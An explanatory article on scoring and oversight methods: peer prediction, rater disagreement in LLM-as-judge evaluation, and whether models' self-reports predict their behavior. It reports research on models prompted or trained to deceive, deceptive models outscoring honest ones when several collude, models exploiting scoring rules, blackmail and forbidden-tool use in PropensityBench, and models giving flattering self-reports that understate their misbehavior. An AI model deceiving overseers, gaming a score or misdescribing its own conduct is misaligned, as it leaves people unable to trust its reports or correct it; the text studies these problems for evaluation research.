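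This calculation doesn't require the raters to be right about quality. Like the judges who rewarded polish, they might all respond to something else, such as attractive packaging. If half of all products have attractive packaging and the 80 and 20 percent rates stay the same, honest raters still expect a score of 0.07. The score shows only that a report contains information about other reports.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium either. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* gives the example of a group that agrees to always report "blue". If all the raters in the product example always report "favorable", each scores 0.31 every time, more than four times what honest raters can expect. The guide suggests that one participant known to be scrupulously honest may be enough to make the others expect honesty, but someone has to know who that participant is.

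This scheme also requires the website to know the probabilities in advance. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) instead asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Answers score well if they are more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict that 20 percent will say "yes" and 30 percent do, each "yes" scores ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, while each "no" scores ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. A respondent who holds a minority view can therefore expect to score best by reporting it, if respondents start from the same background beliefs and the others answer honestly.

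Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose answers rather than to decide how much to pay respondents. Suppose 60 percent of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group predicted that 75 percent would. The correct answer, Harrisburg, is then more popular than predicted, because people who know it also know that many others will get it wrong. MIT News reports that this method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The predictions can't help if nobody knows the right answer, or if those who know it don't expect others to get it wrong.

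### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI models. Several models answer the same question. Another language model, which the researchers call the expert, calculates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The model that supplied the second answer, the source, earns

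ln P(peer's answer | source's answer) − ln P(peer's answer).

The method averages this over all the peers and, if there are several experts, over them too. An expert doesn't have to know the right answer or say which answer is better. In theory, a well-informed source can help an expert predict less informed peers, because someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

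Suppose four models name the capital of Australia. Three answer "Sydney" and one answers "Canberra". The expert starts by giving each answer a probability of 50 percent. Seeing "Sydney" raises its probability that a peer will say "Sydney" to 80 percent, and seeing "Canberra" lowers it to 30 percent. The model that answers "Canberra" scores ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, for each of its three peers. A model that answers "Sydney" scores 0.47 for each of the two peers that agree and −0.92 for the one that doesn't, an average of about 0.01. The wrong answer scores higher because it helps the expert predict the peers' answers better. A model could still do well by answering "Canberra, though many people think it's Sydney", but only if the expert uses the remark.

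Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium with the highest expected score when all the models share the same background beliefs. When beliefs differ, the result holds approximately if there are many varied participants and experts. The formula also removes the reward for always giving the same answer if the expert expects that answer, because an answer that is already certain can't become more probable. But a small language model acting as the expert has no obvious way to detect that the participants have coordinated, so this protection may not exist in practice.

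#### Weak experts and deceptive answers

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. Using an AI judge with seven billion parameters to choose the preferred answers worked less well.

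In another set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. AI judges did worse than guessing at telling them apart when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading answer harms its forecasts more. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to.

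A smaller expert isn't always better, however. The table shows how often the honest copy of a model scored higher than the deceptive copy.

| Expert | Models answering | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | Qwen2.5 3B | 80.4% |
| SmolLM 360M | SmolLM 360M | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.6% |

The 3B expert favored the deceptive copy of a larger model more than half the time, while the 7B expert did well with a smaller one. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so reliably choosing an expert still requires some known answers.

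#### Scores and correct answers

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores correlated with correctness on individual answers. With a Qwen2.5 expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.19. With a 7B expert it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. For a 7B AI judge, the correlation was 0.24. The researchers point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label are usually low even for a useful score, but this doesn't explain the negative correlation.

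Averages over whole subjects matched accuracy better, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peers who solve a mathematics problem correctly tend to follow similar steps, which may help the expert. The scores cover the full reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so the final answer has little effect on them.

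The scores could favor deceptive models even when the models had no explicit agreement to collude. In a group of four with a 7B expert, the scores favored the honest models when one of the four was deceptive, but favored the deceptive models when two or three were. With a 360M expert, the scores still favored the honest models when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Because the scores don't reveal how many models are deceptive, a ranking alone can't show whether the honest models are at the top or the bottom.

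## What accuracy means when human raters disagree

The three-judge formula, the Dawid–Skene algorithm and the methods built on them assume that every item has one right answer, so when raters disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But raters also disagree when a question has more than one defensible answer, and then a rater's estimated error rate partly reflects how unusual their opinions are.

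### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose several people decide whether online comments are toxic. One of them clicks the wrong button, which is a slip. Another doesn't recognize a slur, which is a lack of knowledge or skill. Two others understand a comment but disagree about whether mocking a politician counts as toxic. Neither has made a mistake unless the instructions say how to treat mockery.

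*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces cases like the last one to ambiguity, where the item lacks context, and vagueness, where the instructions don't fully define the property. A single rater may then find both "toxic" and "not toxic" to be reasonable labels.

Asking the same people again can help separate the causes of disagreement, since people seldom repeat a slip on the same item. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes a study in which the anthropologist Boster asked Aguaruna informants to name the manioc varieties growing in gardens. Those who agreed most with the others were also the most consistent on a retest. This suggests that the informants differed mainly in knowledge, because people with firm but unusual opinions would have been consistent while disagreeing with the others.

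### How a minority opinion becomes an error rate

Suppose ten raters decide whether 1,000 comments are offensive. All ten agree that 400 are offensive and 400 are harmless. The other 200 contain swearing aimed at no one, which seven raters consider offensive and three don't. Every rater applies their own standard without error.

The Dawid–Skene algorithm sorts these comments into only two classes. Starting from the majority vote, it puts the 200 disputed comments in the "offensive" class, bringing that class to 600. The three dissenters labeled 400 of those offensive, so the algorithm estimates their sensitivity at 67 percent and their accuracy at 80 percent. The other seven raters get 100 percent on both measures, and further rounds don't change these figures.

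If the panel had instead included three people who count swearing as offensive and seven who don't, the disputed comments would have gone into the "harmless" class. The raters who object to swearing would then be 80 percent accurate, and the others 100 percent. A rater who gives the same answers can therefore be 100 percent accurate on one panel and 80 percent accurate on another.

The three dissenters disagree with the majority on exactly the same comments, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A model with a third class for disputed comments would fit the votes perfectly. But a different standard and a shared misunderstanding would both produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the votes which one the dissenters have.

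### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists often ask questions without knowing the answers or which informants know them. Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory for this situation. It estimates each informant's competence, *D*, which is the probability of knowing the answer rather than guessing it. With *L* possible answers, an informant is right with probability

*D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*.

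For yes/no questions, *D* is therefore the same as the edge over chance. An informant with a competence of 0.7 knows 70 percent of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so is right 85 percent of the time.

Two informants *i* and *j* give the same answer with probability

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*.

Solving this for *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ gives one equation for each pair of informants, as in the three-judge formula. With more than three informants there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues look for the competences that best fit all the equations. They assume that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants answer independently, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question.

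The theory includes a test of whether a single consensus exists. If one answer key explains the agreement, factor analysis, a method for finding the hidden influences behind a table of correlations, should find one dominant factor. Every informant should have a positive value on it, and it should account for several times as much variation as the next factor. Romney and colleagues applied the test to three sets of yes/no answers:

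| | General knowledge | Which diseases are contagious | Which diseases need cold remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | 41 students | 24 Guatemalans | 23 Guatemalans |
| First factor relative to second | 5.1 times | 8.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Negative values on first factor | None | None | 11 |

The general knowledge questions had known answers. Competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the answer key, though the average estimate was slightly too high (0.54 against 0.49). The method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. On the other, most students accepted the false statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, so the method counted the students who answered correctly as wrong.

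The answers about cold remedies failed the test, even after the researchers removed the 11 informants with negative values. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about cold remedies. Competence has no meaning in this case because there is no common answer key.

Even when the data pass, competence means knowing what the group believes, and the group may be wrong. Polio is contagious, but 17 of the 24 informants classified it as not contagious. An informant who classified it correctly disagreed with most of the others, which tends to lower that informant's estimated competence.

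The test also applies to a whole set of questions, so it can miss a dispute over some of them. The ten raters who disagreed about swearing agree on the other 800 comments, so they would pass, with all values positive and a first factor more than five times as large as the second. Romney and colleagues advise against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any one question.

Later versions change parts of the theory. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version in which groups with different beliefs can each have their own answer key. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, divides each respondent's value on the first factor by the value at the 99th percentile. The resulting score compares respondents with one another but is no longer a probability of knowing the answer. The top respondents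 score about 1 even if the group barely agrees.

### Changing the pool of raters

Most datasets have labels from only one group of raters, so nobody can see how another group would have answered. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found two exceptions, and in both, people chose the better of two AI answers. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 comparisons. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts both rated 292 comparisons.

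When a pool of two splits, its majority label depends on an arbitrary rule, and MultiPref's two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of comparisons. Jha therefore concentrated on comparisons where each pool was unanimous:

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools compared | Experts and crowd workers | Authors and experts |
| Comparisons | 2,885 | 246 |
| Different labels, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
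| Opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Across all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, the pools picked opposite winners in 2.5 to 29.8 percent of cases, depending on how split votes were handled. Expertise may explain only part of the difference between the pools, because a second pair of experts would sometimes have disagreed with the first. Jha doesn't measure how often.

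The rankings stayed the same because a model's rank depends on its win rate over many comparisons, where reversals in its favor offset reversals against it. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Adjacent models in the MultiPref ranking were 0.8 to 11.1 points apart, and the closest pair had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one of the six models changed rank in 28 percent of the samples.

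A longer leaderboard with the same range of win rates would have smaller gaps between models. With the same shifts, Jha calculates an 86 percent chance that at least one of ten models would change rank, and over 99.9 percent for 20 models. These projections assume that the shifts follow a bell curve and are unrelated across models, and six models are too few to provide much evidence for either assumption.

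Averaging offers no protection when someone checks an AI judge against individual labels. Jha tested three open models on MultiPref, and all agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority. On comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the gaps were 3.7 to 6.9 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest, matching the crowd 53.8 percent of the time and the experts 46.9 percent. Across all comparisons, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero.

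### AI judges on agreed and disputed items

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides three software datasets into groups by how well the human raters agreed. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (notes describing a change to a program), and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 code snippets.

| What people rated | High consensus | Partial | Low |
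|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries, Java | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Adequacy of summaries, Python | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| How well messages describe what changed | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| How well messages explain why | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Readability of snippets | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The shares aren't comparable across datasets because the thresholds differ. High consensus means unanimity for summaries and messages, but only five of nine raters matching the median for readability snippets. Low consensus means three different scores for a summary, a spread of two or more points for a message, and fewer than three raters at the median for a snippet.

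The commit messages show how the choice of human baseline can affect the result. The figures below are values of Krippendorff's alpha for how well a message explains the reason for a change:

| | All | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the median of six humans | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Humans with one another | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Each human and the median of the other five | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

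On low-consensus messages, GPT-4 scores 0.63 against the median of the six human ratings, and the humans score 0.57 when each is compared with the median of the other five. The difference is within sampling error. The human figure falls to 0.40 when each human is compared with only one other, but this is a harder target than GPT-4's because taking a median removes some of the individual raters' noise.

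Sorting items by disagreement creates another bias. If three raters give a summary 2, 3 and 5, it goes in the low-consensus group because no two of them agree. A fourth rater who played no part in the sorting could easily match the median. GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 on low-consensus summaries. He et al. then put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters to pick the disputed summaries. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead on low-consensus summaries is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

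The bias favors the humans on high-consensus items, because their agreement is perfect by definition if an item must be unanimous to count as high-consensus. When five raters sorted the messages by consensus and the sixth served as the comparison, human agreement on high-consensus "why" messages fell from 1.00 to 0.76. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower than the humans. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.60 and 0.64 over all the "why" messages, lower than GPT-4.

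Disagreement among human raters doesn't explain every AI judge's low correlation with human scores. In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small language model, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Two AI judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. Because the people agreed so closely, these low correlations must come almost entirely from the judges.

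### Majority labels or the distribution of answers

A majority label works well when disagreement comes from slips or uneven skill, because voting removes many individual mistakes. It also suits decisions that need one outcome, such as whether to delete a comment. But it doesn't show how divided the raters were.

Suppose 60 percent of people call a comment toxic. A judge that always answers "toxic" matches the majority label every time, while a judge that answers "toxic" on 60 percent of repeated runs matches it 60 percent of the time. The second judge scores better against the distribution of human answers, because its share of "toxic" answers matches the human share, while the first judge overstates that share by 40 points. A researcher who wants to predict how readers will react needs the second judge, though a moderator may prefer the first.

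Scoring against the distribution requires many raters per item, because three raters can't produce a 60–40 split. It also treats raters' slips as opinions, so a judge would have to reproduce their wrong clicks to get a perfect score. He and colleagues propose a compromise that compares the judge with individual raters but gives more weight to items on which the raters agree more closely than random scores would. The low-consensus "why" messages make up half of that dataset but get 17 percent of the weight.

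Even a complete distribution of ratings can fail to show which answers raters find reasonable if each rater had to choose one. Suppose 60 percent of one group accept only "toxic" and 40 percent accept only "not toxic". In another group, 20 percent accept only "toxic", and the other 80 percent find both answers reasonable and choose between them at random. Both groups produce a 60–40 split, but "toxic" is a reasonable answer to 60 percent of the first group and to everyone in the second.

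Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such groups, however many raters there are, unless the instructions say what to choose when several answers fit. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. If a dataset already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers much of the missing information.

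In experiments with 11 tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31 percent worse than one chosen by their method. The size of this gap depends on an assumption about how often people who rejected a label would also have found it reasonable. The researchers had to simulate this rate because the human data contained only forced choices. When the rate was below roughly 20 to 30 percent, one of the measures that compare distributions of forced choices did nearly as well as their method.

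### Accuracy claims that survive a dispute

Suppose a judge matches the majority label on 720 of 800 items where nearly all raters agree, and on 110 of 200 disputed yes/no items. Its accuracy depends on how the analyst treats the disputed items:

| Treatment of disputed items | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 83% |
| The minority is right | 81% |
| Both answers are acceptable | 92% |
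| Leave them out | 90% |

The claim that the judge is right on 90 percent of the agreed items holds however anyone settles the disputed items. But it covers only 80 percent of the data, and another pool of raters might agree on different items. It also depends on the raters not all having made the same mistake.

For the disputed items, a developer can report how often the judge matches a named pool of raters, how closely its answers follow that pool's distribution, and whether it agrees with the pool as closely as another human would. These claims compare the judge with particular people, so they can be true even if there is no right answer.

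The same qualification applies to accuracy estimated from votes alone. The three raters who tolerated swearing had an estimated accuracy of 80 percent even though they made no slips. Before inferring an error rate from such an estimate, an analyst has to check whether the instructions determine the correct answer on the items where those raters disagreed with the others.

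## What model self-reports reveal about the model speaking

Each model's self-report describes only that model, so if every model gives the same description, it may be true of some and false of others.

In PropensityBench, a set of simulated jobs, an AI agent under growing pressure can use a forbidden tool instead of a safe one. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 model entries how often they would use the forbidden tool, and all 12 answers were "never" or equivalent. In the final test, three entries never used it, and the other nine used it about 42 percent of the time on average.

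Self-reports can also agree closely without being accurate. On a test of demographic bias, the reports of six smaller models had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another. If they were independent readings of a single quantity, as the three-judge formula assumes, each report would correlate with that quantity at √0.74, or 0.86. But the average correlation between a model's report and its own behavior was only 0.35. The models seem to share assumptions about how AI assistants behave, and agreement that comes from those assumptions would inflate the formula's accuracy estimates. Checking a self-report therefore requires measuring the model's behavior.

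### Twelve entries and nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-size models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting each as two entries, one with reasoning and one without. The nine evaluations cover knowledge, demographic bias, giving way to pushback, exploiting a scoring rule, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's policies, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

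Each evaluation measures how often the model behaves a certain way in different kinds of situation, called conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and a user then insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. To get a self-report, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

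The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It measures whether the predictions are higher where the behavior is more common, even if they are all too high or too low. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 on the pushback test because it predicted 0 percent for every subject.

Measured rates contain sampling error, so even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation such a predictor could reach, called the noise ceiling. They kept 93 of 108 combinations of model and evaluation, excluding those where the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the behavior never varied. Because of the second exclusion, the correlations don't count correct answers of "never", such as the denials of the three entries that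 never used the forbidden tool.

### Taking the model out of the question

A model could predict its own behavior from information about itself or from general information about how AI assistants usually behave. To separate these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also tested how well other models' answers and behavior predicted each model's behavior.

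| Information used | Who predicts, and about whom | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A separate AI model, about this model | 0.28 |
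| Exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | No model makes a prediction | 0.53 |

Self-reports based on a description were almost useless for telling which conditions had higher rates. They improved when the model saw the exact items, but the typical result was still only 27 percent of the noise ceiling. Asking about the model itself gave no detectable benefit over asking about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within sampling error.

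With only a description, the general question did better, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the whole description in the third person.

The 0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging, which cancels noise in individual answers. When individual answers were compared instead, models' item-based predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. In one case, Llama 3.3 predicted its own accuracy across exam subjects with a correlation of 0.07, while five other models, asked about Llama 3.3 by name, reached 0.29 to 0.50.

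Access to its own record didn't give a model a special advantage either. Models predicted themselves from their own records about as well as they predicted other models from those models' records (0.24 and 0.25).

One result is consistent with some self-knowledge. The item-based self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behavior after accounting for other models' average behavior (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). But this could also come from reading the items well, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

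Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the leading models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

Blandfort and Pawar made 13 predictions before scoring the final test. Nine held exactly, one held in part and three failed. One of the three failed because an earlier sign that models' self-reports were more accurate on two evaluations didn't reappear in the final data.

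### The flattering shift

Models answer differently when the question names them than when it asks about AI agents in general. Across six evaluations of harmful behavior, the rates that models gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models were shown the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models gave higher rates for themselves.

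The table shows how far, in percentage points, the answers based on a description were from the measured rates. Negative numbers mean the models gave rates that were too low. Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.

| | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a scoring rule | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Harmful acts such as blackmail | −33 | −17 | −17 |
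| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Giving way to pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Misusing tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Breaking an airline's policies | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |

The 15-point gap is between two kinds of answer, not between self-reports and behavior. Adding 15 points to every self-reported rate would still leave the rates for tool misuse 27 points too low, and it would make the rates for exploiting a scoring rule 13 points too high.

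A constant correction also can't show which situations are riskier, because adding the same number to every report doesn't change their order or their correlation with the model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10, 30 and 50 percent of cases in three situations but reports 0 percent for all of them. Adding 15 points makes every report 15 percent. If the model had reported 20, 10 and 0 percent, the corrected figures would be 35, 25 and 15 percent, still in the wrong order. Some models did get the order wrong on the pushback test, rating themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave way most.

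Asking models about AI agents in general reduces the flattery, but it also changes the answers in other ways. In a follow-up with the six smaller models and the exact items, the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.43 across conditions. For 27 percent of items, a model predicted exactly 0 for itself but a higher figure for AI agents in general, while the reverse happened for 3 percent. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency.

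### The model-specific share of behavior

Self-knowledge can only help to the extent that a model's behavior differs from what other models' behavior would predict. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share as

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the other models account for 44 percent of the reliable variation between conditions, and the remaining 56 percent is model-specific. The table gives the model-specific share for six evaluations, along with the correlations for three ways of predicting the behavior.

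| | Model-specific share | Self-report from a description | Self-prediction from exact items | Other models' average behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Exploiting a scoring rule | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Misusing tools | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Handing customers to a human | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
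| Breaking an airline's policies | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

On the knowledge test, models find largely the same subjects hard, so a self-report adds little. Someone who wants to know where a new model is likely to be weak can use other models' results instead. On the airline policy test, neither other models' behavior nor the self-report helps predict how a model will behave, so a developer has to measure the model directly. That test has only seven conditions per model, and even in the item-based version the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so its low correlations are weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

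Models can have very different rates even when the model-specific share is low. For example, a model that is 20 points less accurate than the class average in every subject has a model-specific share of zero. The class average ranks the subjects perfectly for that model but is 20 points too high in each one. Across all nine evaluations, the average of other models was almost unbiased, but it missed a model's rate by 18 points on average, compared with 25 for self-reports.

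The share is an upper bound on what a self-report could add, because a model may be unable to describe some of the behavior that is specific to it. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### Differences between models

Someone choosing between models may care more about how cautious or talkative each one is than about where it misbehaves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether self-reports reveal such differences between models. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people, so a poor match between self-reports and behavior might have come from asking about the wrong traits. Contreras instead wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each question to every model 30 times.

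The answers grouped into five traits. To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary prompts. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
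| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval of −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, so inconsistent answers don't explain the low correlation.

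Noise in the human ratings limits how high these correlations can be. A measure with a reliability of 0.31 can't be expected to have a correlation above √0.31, or 0.56, with anything else, and one with a reliability of 0.62 has a limit of 0.79. Noise therefore can't explain the result for guardedness, where people and AI judges agreed fairly well but the self-reports had a slightly negative correlation with the human ratings. The result for verbosity is less clear. Correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, but with 25 models the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

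The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of rating scales, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the scales. Also, 20 prompts can show only some of a model's behavior.

Validating the self-reports against AI judges instead of human raters would have given a more favorable result for responsiveness. Self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it is consistent with the possibility that AI judges and self-reports reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

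In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how 18 models carry out everyday tasks, using 23 features such as whether an agent asks questions before it answers. Models correctly reported their own most common behavior on about half of the features. Even these correct reports may not come from self-knowledge, because two models' behavior overlapped by about 80 percent on average, so a good guess about AI agents in general might be as accurate.

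### Explanations of single answers

Models do better when they explain a particular answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other AI models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' errors, depending on the model.

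To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These explanations also helped, but less. The share of errors eliminated was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations, which did better in all five families tested.

That advantage is consistent but small. If predictors get 30 percent of questions wrong without an explanation, eliminating another 3 percent of those errors adds about one correct prediction per 100 questions. An outside model's explanation provides roughly nine tenths of the benefit. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, in which most of the useful information was also available without consulting the model.

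Explanations can also mislead. For 5 to 15 percent of question pairs, depending on the model, every predictor gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

### Stated preferences

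Preferences can predict behavior very well when the two are closely related. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models make pairwise choices among 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which recipient to support. The rank correlations between preferences and advice were 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less.

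The link weakened as the behavior became less like the original question. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tool use, preferences made no detectable difference.

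Choosing a recipient and recommending one are nearly the same task, so this result doesn't conflict with the poor self-reports about broader tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that studies like this lack a baseline from other models. If most models prefer the same recipients, one model's preferences could predict another's advice.

Consistent choices in one setting don't guarantee that a model will show the same preferences in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4 percent of new choices by seven models. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models appeared more concerned about their partners and the environment when asked directly about their preferences than when playing strategic games.

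### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to predict its own responses predicted them better than a second model trained on the first one's behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as evidence that a model has inside information about itself, but contrasts it with a study in which models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

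The advantage may also have a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. The same argument could apply to Mayne and colleagues' result, since their outside explanations came from different model families. If so, the predictions could still be useful, but the advantage wouldn't show that the model had examined its own workings.

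Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training with four models. The table compares how often each model predicted a feature of its next response, such as the second word, with how well its self-reports tracked its behavior across conditions.

| | Correct predictions about the next response, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
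| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training therefore taught the models to predict single responses but little about their general tendencies. This reconciles much of the positive and negative evidence. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that while a model reads a prompt, its internal state already contains information about its next response, but not about how often it would behave a certain way across many prompts. They haven't tested this directly.

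They also trained models on their own measured rates. This improved predictions of the behavior covered by the training but had no broad effect on other evaluations. The training also changed how the models behaved, so a trained model's report could partly describe its behavior before training.

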